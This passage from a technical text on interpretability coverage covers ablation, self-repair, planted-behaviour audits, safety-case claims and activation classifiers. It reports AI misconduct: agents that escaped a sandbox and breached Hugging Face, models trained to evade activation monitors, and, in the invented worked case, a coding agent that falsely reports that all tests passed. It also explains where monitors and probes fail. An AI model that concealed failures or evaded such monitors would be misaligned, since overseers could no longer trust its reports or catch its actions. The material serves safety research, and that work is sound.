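The model's last output is a list of probabilities, and ordinary software turns it into text. With temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

With the example's logits of 5 and 1, "Sure" has a probability of 0.03% at temperature 0.5, 1.8% at temperature 1 and 6.5% at temperature 1.5. If the software always picks the most likely token, "Sure" never appears, however many times a tester repeats the prompt.

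Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the first row of the example, "Sorry" reaches the threshold alone, so the software discards "Sure". In the second row, "Sorry" has only 91.7%, so the software keeps "Sure" and picks it 8.3% of the time. A component that no token reads has therefore made "Sure" an occasional reply instead of an impossible one. Attribution to the logits would not explain the change, and a test that always picks the most likely token would not reveal it.

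### Running the checks

The most direct check is to run each important intervention twice, once with the denominators frozen and once with the model recomputing them. If an experiment allows everything after the intervention to change, the developer can freeze only the denominators for the comparison, so that changes in attention don't confuse the result. The developer should measure probabilities or entropy as well as the top token, because an entropy neuron can change both without changing the top token. If the results of the two runs differ greatly, the frozen graph does not explain the effect. A small difference supports the graph only for that component and prompt.

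Recording the denominators takes little storage. Llama-3.1-8B has 65 per token, two in each of its 32 layers and one at the end, compared with 4,096 numbers for a single stream vector. Gemma 2 also normalizes each sublayer's output, which adds two more denominators per layer. A developer can compare the denominators between test prompts and ordinary use. A marked difference in the final one would be a reason to look for neurons that control confidence, though it would not identify them.

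A developer can look for entropy neurons without running any text by folding $\gamma$ into the unembedding, finding the directions the unembedding reads least, and calculating how much of each last-layer neuron's output lies in them. Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 1% of directions for most models. Neurons with large output weights and a high share of their output in these directions are candidates for the ablation test with frozen and live denominators. The method covers only the last MLP, because later layers could use what an earlier neuron writes in those directions.

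The developer should also read at least one site after the last MLP, preferably the final stream, its normalization denominator and the logits. The stream there contains everything the layers have written, and the unembedding is known, so the developer can measure how the output changes without a trained dictionary. This reading can show that the last layers changed a prediction, but explaining the change still requires tools in those layers. For claims about how often the model produces some output, the developer should apply the deployed system's logit cap, temperature and cutoff to the recorded logits.

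## Testing whether the unread part matters

Running an intervention with frozen and then with live denominators shows whether one kind of unread site matters for one effect. A coverage table usually lists many more unread sites, and a reviewer can ask the same question about each. A researcher can try to answer it by switching off everything except the instrumented part, holding the instrumented readings fixed while the rest changes, or planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether the tools find it.

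### Keeping only the instrumented part

We can test whether a set of instrumented units, such as features, neurons or heads, is enough to produce a refusal. We leave those units alone and replace the activation of every other unit with a constant, usually its average over some reference prompts. If the model still refuses, the instrumented units are sufficient for refusal on the tested prompts.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, pair this test with its opposite. With $S$ for the chosen set, $z_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its average, the two interventions are

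$$z_i^{\text{keep}} = \begin{cases} z_i & i \in S\\ \mu_i & i \notin S\end{cases} \qquad\qquad z_i^{\text{remove}} = \begin{cases} \mu_i & i \in S\\ z_i & i \notin S\end{cases}$$

Keeping only $S$ measures how much of the behaviour the set can produce alone, and removing $S$ measures how much the model loses without it. Researchers often put the keep-only result on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance:

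$$F = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average value.

For an SAE, the keep-only test feeds the reconstruction without the error into the later layers, which run as usual. A score near 1 shows that the features carried what those layers needed, but not that anyone understands what the layers did with it. A replacement score can't substitute for this test because it measures paths through a graph, not the behaviour of an altered model.

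The choice of reference prompts can make an important component look unimportant. If every prompt contains a harmful request, an unread head's average activation may still carry the information that the request is harmful, so replacing the head's activation with that average only partly removes its effect. Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts reduces the problem. Replacing activations with zero avoids it but can push the model further from its normal operation. Yan and colleagues use averages for their main comparisons and repeat one evaluation with zeros, because results can depend on which replacement is used.

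The scale of $F$ can also be misleading when the intact model hardly favours one answer, because the denominator is then close to zero and a single prompt can produce an extreme score. In the plural-verb experiment on Gemma 2 2B, such outliers are apparently why the circuit scored 0.83 on the full set but 0.53 on sentences where the model clearly favoured one answer. A reviewer should ask for the scores of individual prompts as well as the average.

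### Holding the readings fixed

A more direct test asks whether the output can change while the tool's readings stay the same. Take a prompt $P$ that the model refuses and a similar prompt $Q$ that it answers. For an SAE, run the model on $P$ and replace the activation vector with

$$\tilde{x} = f_P W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} + \text{error}_Q$$

which combines the features from $P$ with the error from $Q$. If the model now answers, the error contained something that mattered for the refusal. For unread heads, the researcher copies their outputs from the run on $Q$ and resets every instrumented unit to its value on $P$.

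Features and errors from different prompts may never occur together in normal use, and the mismatch alone could change the output. The error from a second refused prompt can serve as a control. If it disturbs the refusal as much as the error from $Q$ does, the test gives little evidence about what the error contains.

Results depend on where the researcher holds the readings fixed. In the plural-verb experiment, replacing the SAE errors with their average ruined the model's performance, but holding a few later features at their original values restored it. On this task, then, the errors mattered largely through features that later SAEs could read. In a similar comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, swapping only what the Jacobian lens could not read rarely changed the model's answer.

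A behaviour can pass this test without being legible. In the exclusive-or example, the two years determine whether they match, so the behaviour would pass even though no feature represents the mismatch. A behaviour can also pass falsely if another component makes up for the change.

### Self-repair

Self-repair complicates any experiment that removes a component. To measure it, researchers compare two quantities. The direct effect is what a component's own output adds to a token's logit through the unembedding. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they remove the component and let everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

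$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing components can't explain the result.

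Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads on general text in several model families. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the total effect, and on some tokens the correct logit rose after the removal. A reviewer therefore can't correct for self-repair by using the 70% figure to scale up every measured effect.

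Part of the repair comes from the final normalization. A head that supports the right answer often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and lowers the denominator. If the denominator falls from $S$ to $S'$ and no later component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

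For a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. The 2% change in the denominator therefore offsets 38% of the direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes about 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, the first reading gives 0.15 and the second 0.09. They treat the figure as rough. They also recommend either freezing normalization during the removal or avoiding replacement with zeros, which changes the stream's length most.

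### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose a model refuses a request, favoring "Sorry" over "Sure" by a margin of 5.0. An interpretability tool reads head A but not head B, and either head can produce most of the refusal on its own.

| Heads removed | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 0% |
| A | 4.5 | 10% |
| B | 4.5 | 10% |
| A and B | 0.5 | 90% |

Removing either the instrumented head A or the unread head B alone causes a 10% loss, so a developer who tests only one of them could conclude that it hardly matters. Removing both causes a 90% loss, which is 70 percentage points more than the two individual losses combined. Removing B causes a loss of 80 percentage points once A is absent, compared with 10 while A is present.

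The keep-only test would also be misleadingly reassuring. It shows that A is sufficient for the refusal, since 90% of the margin remains with A intact and B at its average, but it doesn't show that A is unnecessary. Because A is unnecessary, a safety measure that relied on switching it off would change little, and on another prompt B might produce the behaviour while A stays inactive. The developer needs all four rows of the table to see this.

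Three attention heads in GPT-2 small help it complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 0.28 (11%) from 2.57. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

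Freezing a backup head at its original output separates its response to the removal of other heads from what it was already doing. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the eight backups, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Kamath and colleagues saw a related effect when they steered heads in Haiku with the others frozen. In GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalization denominators fixed, so normalization was not the main cause of the increase.

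### Finding the backups

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs, too many to remove one pair at a time on a large set of prompts. Gong and colleagues instead measure each candidate head's effect once with the known heads present and once with them removed, then rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes about 2,000 runs per prompt for one instrumented head in Llama.

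In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This success depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the method identified the backups no better than chance.

The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on GPT-2 small, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. The method can also miss a backup that takes over only after the first backup has been removed. A developer can reduce this risk by adding each discovered backup to the removed set and repeating the search.

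It is less clear whether backups are really inactive beforehand. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the removed signal. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's judgment on whether a statement was true. Instead of only removing this signal, they varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a nearly straight line,

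$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution without the signal. A unit with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, whose support for the judgment grows as the signal weakens. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 after the signal disappears. No unit has switched on in response to a loss.

Of 81 later units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Their main evidence also comes from a single true-or-false task. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shorten the stream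 the way removing an aligned head does.

The disagreement affects what a tool can detect. A tool could detect an active counterweight during an ordinary run, and Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of these links from the weights alone. A truly inactive backup leaves no such sign. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name task behaved as counterweights. The backups' combined contribution of 0.57 before any removal also suggests that not all of them are inactive.

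### Planting a known behaviour

In the third experiment, a developer trains a model to have a behaviour that the researcher knows, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Some auditors have to work without the interpretability tools, because those with the tools could succeed through conversation with the model alone. The experiment should also include some models without a planted behaviour, to measure false alarms.

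In 2025, Anthropic audited a model with a planted hidden objective. To use the audit as evidence about a site in the model, a reviewer needs to know what the auditors read there and whether they could have found the objective without reading it. Two of the audit's techniques don't require activations. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the other has it continue plain text outside the chat format.

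Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both techniques again in *AuditBench*, a much larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, by training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

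| Access in addition to ordinary chat | Where it reads or changes the model | Result over all models |
|---|---|---|
| none | text | 35.5% success |
| plain-text continuation, with a helper model | text | 58.0% success |
| writing the user's turn, with a helper model | text | 53.2% success |
| starting the model's reply, with a helper model | text | 51.6% success |
| SAE or logit lens | activations at layer 50 | little benefit |
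| activation oracle (a model that describes activations) | activations at layer 40 | better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| steering towards honesty | activations at layer 40 | 22.3% success |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each technique, and without it the text techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The tools that use activations helped most on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On those models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%.

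These results don't show that the behaviours sit outside layers 40 and 50. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in particular contexts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor could have useful readings and still fail, because it seldom used the tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or drew no hypothesis from what it saw. The decoder may also miss information that is present at the site it reads, as the SAE did in the earlier audit of reward-model bias. A planting experiment should therefore score the raw readings separately from the auditor's answer.

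### Are planted behaviours easier to read?

A planted behaviour comes from a short, narrow course of training, which can leave unusual traces. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured these traces by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' middle-layer residual streams over ordinary web text, then decoding the result into words. In models trained on documents about baking cakes, some of these words revealed the planted topic even though the web text was unrelated. A behaviour that arises during ordinary training may leave no such traces, and an auditor would usually have no otherwise identical model without the behaviour to use for comparison.

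Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor did better on models that had learned a behaviour from documents than on those that had learned it from examples. The documents describe the behaviour in words, which may give the model a description that a tool or a prompt could bring out.

But a realistic model isn't always a harder test. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 small models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens revealed more about a quirk when the model had kept more of its original abilities. The correlation between how much the lens revealed and the model's general knowledge was 0.76. Crude training can evidently damage a model in ways that make the planted behaviour harder to read.

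They then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B and audited 163 versions. Among versions with a racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge showed more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (correlation 0.49). Among versions with a gender bias, those that kept better conversational ability showed fewer relevant words (−0.40). The auditor's success without activation tools correlated strongly with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (0.79). These results are all correlational and compare planted behaviours only with each other, so they can't show how well the tools would find a similar bias learned in ordinary training.

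### Does anything sit only in the unread part?

There is good evidence that safety-relevant computation could happen where tools don't read. Haiku compared a banana with its stated colour inside attention scores, and only the result reached the residual stream. Entropy neurons change a model's confidence through a denominator that none of the tools in the coverage table decodes. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone as an irrelevant component. None of these mechanisms is inherently limited to harmless tasks.

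There is much less evidence that such computation sits only in unread components. The closest case is again the audit of reward-model bias, where a developer who read only the later layer could have missed the root cause. But the information was still in the residual stream, and a tool of the same kind found it at another layer. Haiku's comparison of colours also left a readable result in the residual stream.

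A sceptic can reply that the lack of a clear case is weak reassurance. Researchers mostly study behaviours that they planted or noticed in a model's text, and most of their tools read the residual stream or the MLPs. They would therefore be unlikely to report a behaviour that rarely appears in text and depends on unread attention scores. Researchers have also trained models to evade tools that read activations, which shows that such failures are possible but not how often they arise without such training.

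To show convincingly that an unread component matters, researchers would have to produce a behaviour reliably, show that their tools detect comparable behaviours at the instrumented sites, and find no sign of this one there. They would also have to change the behaviour by altering an unread component while the instrumented readings stay fixed. If many attempts across different behaviours ended with the opposite result, they would support partial instrumentation much better than the present lack of examples does.

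## Stating coverage in an assurance argument

Nobody has shown that dangerous computation sits entirely in the parts of a model that tools don't read, and nobody has ruled it out. A developer therefore has to word a safety claim so that it is true either way. Let X be something the developer worries about, such as the model hiding a failed test from its user. The developer could make any of these claims:

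- an observation claim: "We found no sign of X at these sites."
- a detection claim: "X would have shown at these sites."
- an absence claim: "The model does not compute X."

They can sound alike in a summary, but they need very different evidence.

| Claim | Needed from the coverage table | Needed from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the sites marked "read", with layers, token positions and dictionary | the prompts, and a definition of a "sign" chosen before looking |
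| Detection | the same, plus the later and unread sites where X could form | detection and false-alarm rates on models known to have X, which acquired it in different ways |
| Absence | no untouched row that could carry X | near-perfect detection on every kind of input the model could receive |

### From finding nothing to ruling something out

An observation claim can be true even if the tool doesn't work, since a broken tool also finds nothing. How much the finding reduces the risk depends on the detection rate $d$, the chance that the tool responds when X is present, and the false-alarm rate $f$. If the developer gave X a probability of $p$ beforehand, the probability after finding no sign is

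$$P(X \mid \text{no sign}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p$ at 10% and $f$ at 5%, a detection rate of 90% lowers the probability of X to 1.2%. A detection rate of 50% lowers it only to 5.5%. If the detection rate is also 5%, the probability stays at 10%.

Researchers usually estimate $d$ by planting behaviours in models. Suppose that a developer plants X in $n$ models independently and the tool finds it every time. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is then $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 5% for one model, 37% for three, 81% for 14 and 95% for 59. The calculation also assumes that the planted models are a random sample of the ways in which X could arise. They are not, because researchers plant X only in ways they know how to.

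*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers report every test result alongside the claim it supports, and that each type of evidence have a computed upper limit on the confidence it can justify. Interpretability findings don't have such a limit yet, and according to the paper they will probably need their own model of how the evidence arises. The bound for planted models is at most a first step toward such a limit.

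To claim that X is absent, a developer needs more than a high detection rate. They have to define X precisely enough to recognize it in any form, including forms that no single feature expresses, and account for every untouched row. Safety arguments rarely need to show that X is absent, because the system only has to be acceptably safe in its context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A developer can often meet that standard by showing that X would be noticed in time or could do little damage there.

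### A case that rests on internal evidence

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for a hypothetical model at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a level that its safety policy had not yet defined. In the sketches, the developers can't rule out that the model could sabotage their tests. One sketch relies mainly on feature dictionaries at all layers. The developers look for features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and end any session in which one becomes active.

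This argument depends on the claim that reasoning consistent enough to cause a bad outcome will very probably activate those features. To support this claim, the developers build three misaligned models. In each, some of the chosen features are active in every instance of harmful behaviour, and switching them off prevents the behaviour. A red team then tries to produce a misaligned model that gets past the whole procedure. The developers also never train the model against the features, because that could teach it to avoid activating them.

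Anthropic listed missing features as a weakness that seems hard to deal with. It also noted that a feature may be harmful only as part of a particular circuit, and that a long context might change the model's representations so much that the features no longer detect strategic reasoning. The list of limitations omits unread attention scores, and "all layers" does not specify which site in each layer the dictionaries read. Anthropic judged that none of the three sketches fully succeeded.

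Another of the sketches assumes that the model may be malign and relies on limiting the harm it can do. The developers give it honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and have to show that the model can't distinguish them from real use. They train a linear probe on the residual stream to separate the two and treat weak performance as reassuring. Anthropic worried that the probe might be too sensitive and pick up accidental differences that the model would never use. But the probe could also be too weak, because a linear probe can fail completely one layer before the model computes the answer, as in the exclusive-or example.

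### Risk reports and safety-case papers

In 2025, Anthropic released a report from a pilot exercise on the misalignment risks of its models at the time. The company had never prepared a complete argument of this kind, and it meant the report to show roughly what one would look like. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on Claude Opus 4, which involved hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found the usual three pillars of such arguments (capability, alignment and control) inadequate for current models. Internal evidence is not one of these pillars, so it has to support one of them. A list of pathways is useful here because a reviewer can ask which sites each pathway would have to involve.

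*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives interpretability a smaller role. It argues that nobody can list all the hazards of an AI system in advance, and it lists interpretability among the ways to investigate failures that testing has already revealed. It also requires evidence that evaluation coverage is complete. This differs from reading many sites, because a developer could test every kind of task while reading only one layer, and reading every layer on a handful of prompts would still leave tasks untested.

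An assurance argument can include the weaknesses of the tools it relies on. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to identify the simplifications in their reasoning and show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. Frozen attention is one such simplification. It may be true enough for explaining how a model joins two pieces of a word, but it clearly isn't for explaining how the model picks an answer in a multiple-choice test.

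Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to keep a register of what they don't understand and whether it matters. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and looking for gaps in understanding led them to change both the system and the argument. They wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

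Feature labels need the same caution. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tested AI-assisted audits of policy texts and found that internal evidence could mislead when auditors treated labels as findings. It helped more when the passage remained the main evidence. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls incomplete coverage "The Partial Coverage Issue" and uses it as an example of a topic that deserves a warning box.

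### Activation classifiers as a first alarm

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that the guidelines concern alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

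One of the guidelines is to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress when crossed. Such a threshold relies on the claim that the tool detects this recognition. If the tool misses most instances, the run stays below the threshold and continues.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that OpenAI already uses in its monitoring. They examine activations at every sampled token, meaning every token the model generates, and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. To complete a coverage table, a reviewer would also need to know which layer and site the classifiers read, and whether they run on the prompt.

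OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company uses several layers of protection to reduce its dependence on any single one. How much this helps depends on how the layers connect. Suppose the classifiers and the investigators each catch 90% of real problems, independently. If both examine everything, together they catch 99%. If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, the system catches 81%, and a problem that the classifiers can't read never reaches the investigators. A developer who describes activation classifiers as one layer among several should therefore state what else can start an investigation.

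OpenAI tested the expanded system on its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that a replay of the recorded activity produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence for a detection claim about that attack, but weaker evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI built the expanded system afterward and knew what to look for. The replay also tested all the layers together, so it can't support a claim about the classifiers alone.

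Outside assessors are starting to examine such claims separately. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and, as a separate claim, whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Separating the two is sensible because finding no attempts is evidence that none occurred only if someone would have noticed them. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess. Goodfire will analyze model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, so its work may improve the models more than it supports a formal argument.

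### How complete does the reading have to be?

People disagree about whether internal evidence should count at all while so much of a model is unread. One argument for aiming at a near-complete account is that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence about whether it deceives people. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), comparing reliance on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He set 2027 as the target for reliably detecting most model problems.

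He also acknowledged that this was far off. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less. But he wrote that every advance helps to diagnose problems, so he doesn't insist on complete coverage before anyone uses the results.

A stricter position holds that partial reading fails where people need it most. Developers can check a tool on problems that already show up in behaviour, but they look inside a model to find problems that don't. If training penalizes visible signs of a bad plan, any bad plans that remain may be ones the tools can't read.

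*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. The paper recommends that researchers start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and add complexity only once these have failed. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognize tests, where simple steering of activations worked better than complex methods.

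Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

The best reply to the pragmatists is that their proxy tasks have known answers, so success on them shows that a method finds things researchers could already check. The methods in a portfolio may also miss the same cases. If a monitor of written reasoning and an activation probe each miss 10% of harmful plans, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but 5% when the probe misses half of the plans that the monitor misses.

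The pragmatists can reply that developers already make release decisions, with or without internal evidence, and that the other evidence is incomplete too. A probe with a measured miss rate improves such a decision even if nobody can explain the rest of the model. Waiting for a complete account would not guarantee an answer either, since a tool can read every site without explaining why a behaviour occurs.

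Both arguments are sound for the claims they concern. The stricter position is right that partial reading can't support claims of absence. A layered safety argument doesn't need those claims, but it does need informative detection rates. The most useful rate is how often the internal tool catches a problem that every other safeguard has missed, and developers seldom report it.

### A worked case with 40 layers

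The following case is invented. A company uses a 40-layer model with ordinary attention as a coding agent. In 14 of 2,000 transcripts, the model told the user that all tests had passed when one had failed. The company wants to argue that these were honest mistakes. X is therefore concealment, in which the model represents that a test failed and reports the opposite. The company has this evidence:

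1. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 20, which its researchers ran at every token position of all 2,000 transcripts. They chose six features with labels such as "hiding something" and flagged a transcript if any of them crossed a threshold. None of the 14 false reports was flagged. Of the other 1,986 transcripts, 40 were, mostly because they contained code that hides part of a web page.
2. Transcoders for all 40 MLPs, which the researchers used to build attribution graphs for five of the false reports, with attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen. In each graph, a "success" feature at a log line such as "212 passed" led to the word "passed" in the report.
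3. One copy of the model that the researchers trained to conceal failures. The SAE flagged 92 of 100 transcripts in which it did so. The researchers had set the threshold on the same 100 transcripts.

The coverage table looks like this:

| Site | SAE, on 2,000 transcripts | Transcoder graphs, on 5 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | untouched | starting points, not decomposed |
| Queries, keys, scores, pattern | untouched | untouched (frozen) |
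| Weighted sum of values, attention output | untouched | untouched |
| MLP input | untouched | partly read |
| Inside the MLP, MLP output | untouched | replaced |
| Stream after the layer | read after layer 20 only | untouched |
| Normalization denominators | untouched | untouched (frozen) |
| Logits | untouched | end point for "passed" |

We can now compare the company's draft with the table.

| Draft claim | Decision | Reason |
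|---|---|---|
| "The model does not conceal failed tests." | strike out | no tool reads the attention scores, and the SAE reads 1 of 40 layers |
| "Our tools cover all layers." | strike out | only the transcoders do, on five reports, and they cover only the MLPs |
| "The graphs show that the model misread the log." | strike out | the graphs don't explain why the model attended to the line about passing tests |
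| "The SAE detects 92% of concealment." | narrow | the figure comes from one trained copy and from the transcripts used to set the threshold |
| "The SAE found no sign of concealment in the 14 false reports." | keep | add the site, the features and the threshold |

The graphs don't establish that the model overlooked the failure. A model that detected the failure and then attended to the passing line in order to report it could produce the same graphs.

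Even a 92% detection rate wouldn't establish that none of the 14 reports was a concealment. If $k$ of them were, and the SAE misses each one independently with probability 8%, the chance that it misses all of them is $0.08^k$. This is 8% for one concealment and 0.6% for two. The next table shows how quickly this chance rises as the detection rate falls.

| Assumed detection rate | Fewest concealments that would make "none flagged" unlikely (below 5%) |
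|---|---|
| 92% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | none (49% likely even if all 14 were concealments) |

The rate in the last row is the lower bound from a single successful planted model, so the data can't exclude it for concealment that arises in some other way. The company can accurately write:

> In 14 transcripts, the model reported that all tests had passed when one had failed. We checked these transcripts for six SAE features that we associate with concealment, reading the residual stream after layer 20 at every token position. No feature crossed its threshold. The same check flagged 92 of the 100 transcripts we had used to set the thresholds, which came from one copy of the model that we had trained to conceal failures. We do not know how often the check would flag concealment that a model learned in another way.

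It should list its doubts beside the claim, with the work that could reduce each:

1. The 92% is probably too high, because the researchers tuned the threshold on the same transcripts. They can measure it again on new ones from the same copy, which is cheap.
2. The model may decide what to report after layer 20. Probes for the failed test and for the intention to hide it, at several later layers, would help to find out.
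3. Attention may direct the model away from the failure. The researchers could expand the attention scores for the 14 reports, or move the failing line in the log and see whether the report changes.
4. Concealment from ordinary training may activate other features than concealment from a short, narrow course of training. Further copies, which learn it from documents or from rewards, would test this.
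5. The dictionary may have no feature for this kind of concealment. A nonlinear probe at layer 20, with suitable controls, could find a sign that the six features miss.

The company can also run the tests itself after each task and compare the results with the model's report. This would catch every false report about those tests, whether the model was mistaken or lying, without reading any activations. The company would then need the SAE result only to decide how far to trust the model on tasks it can't check this way.
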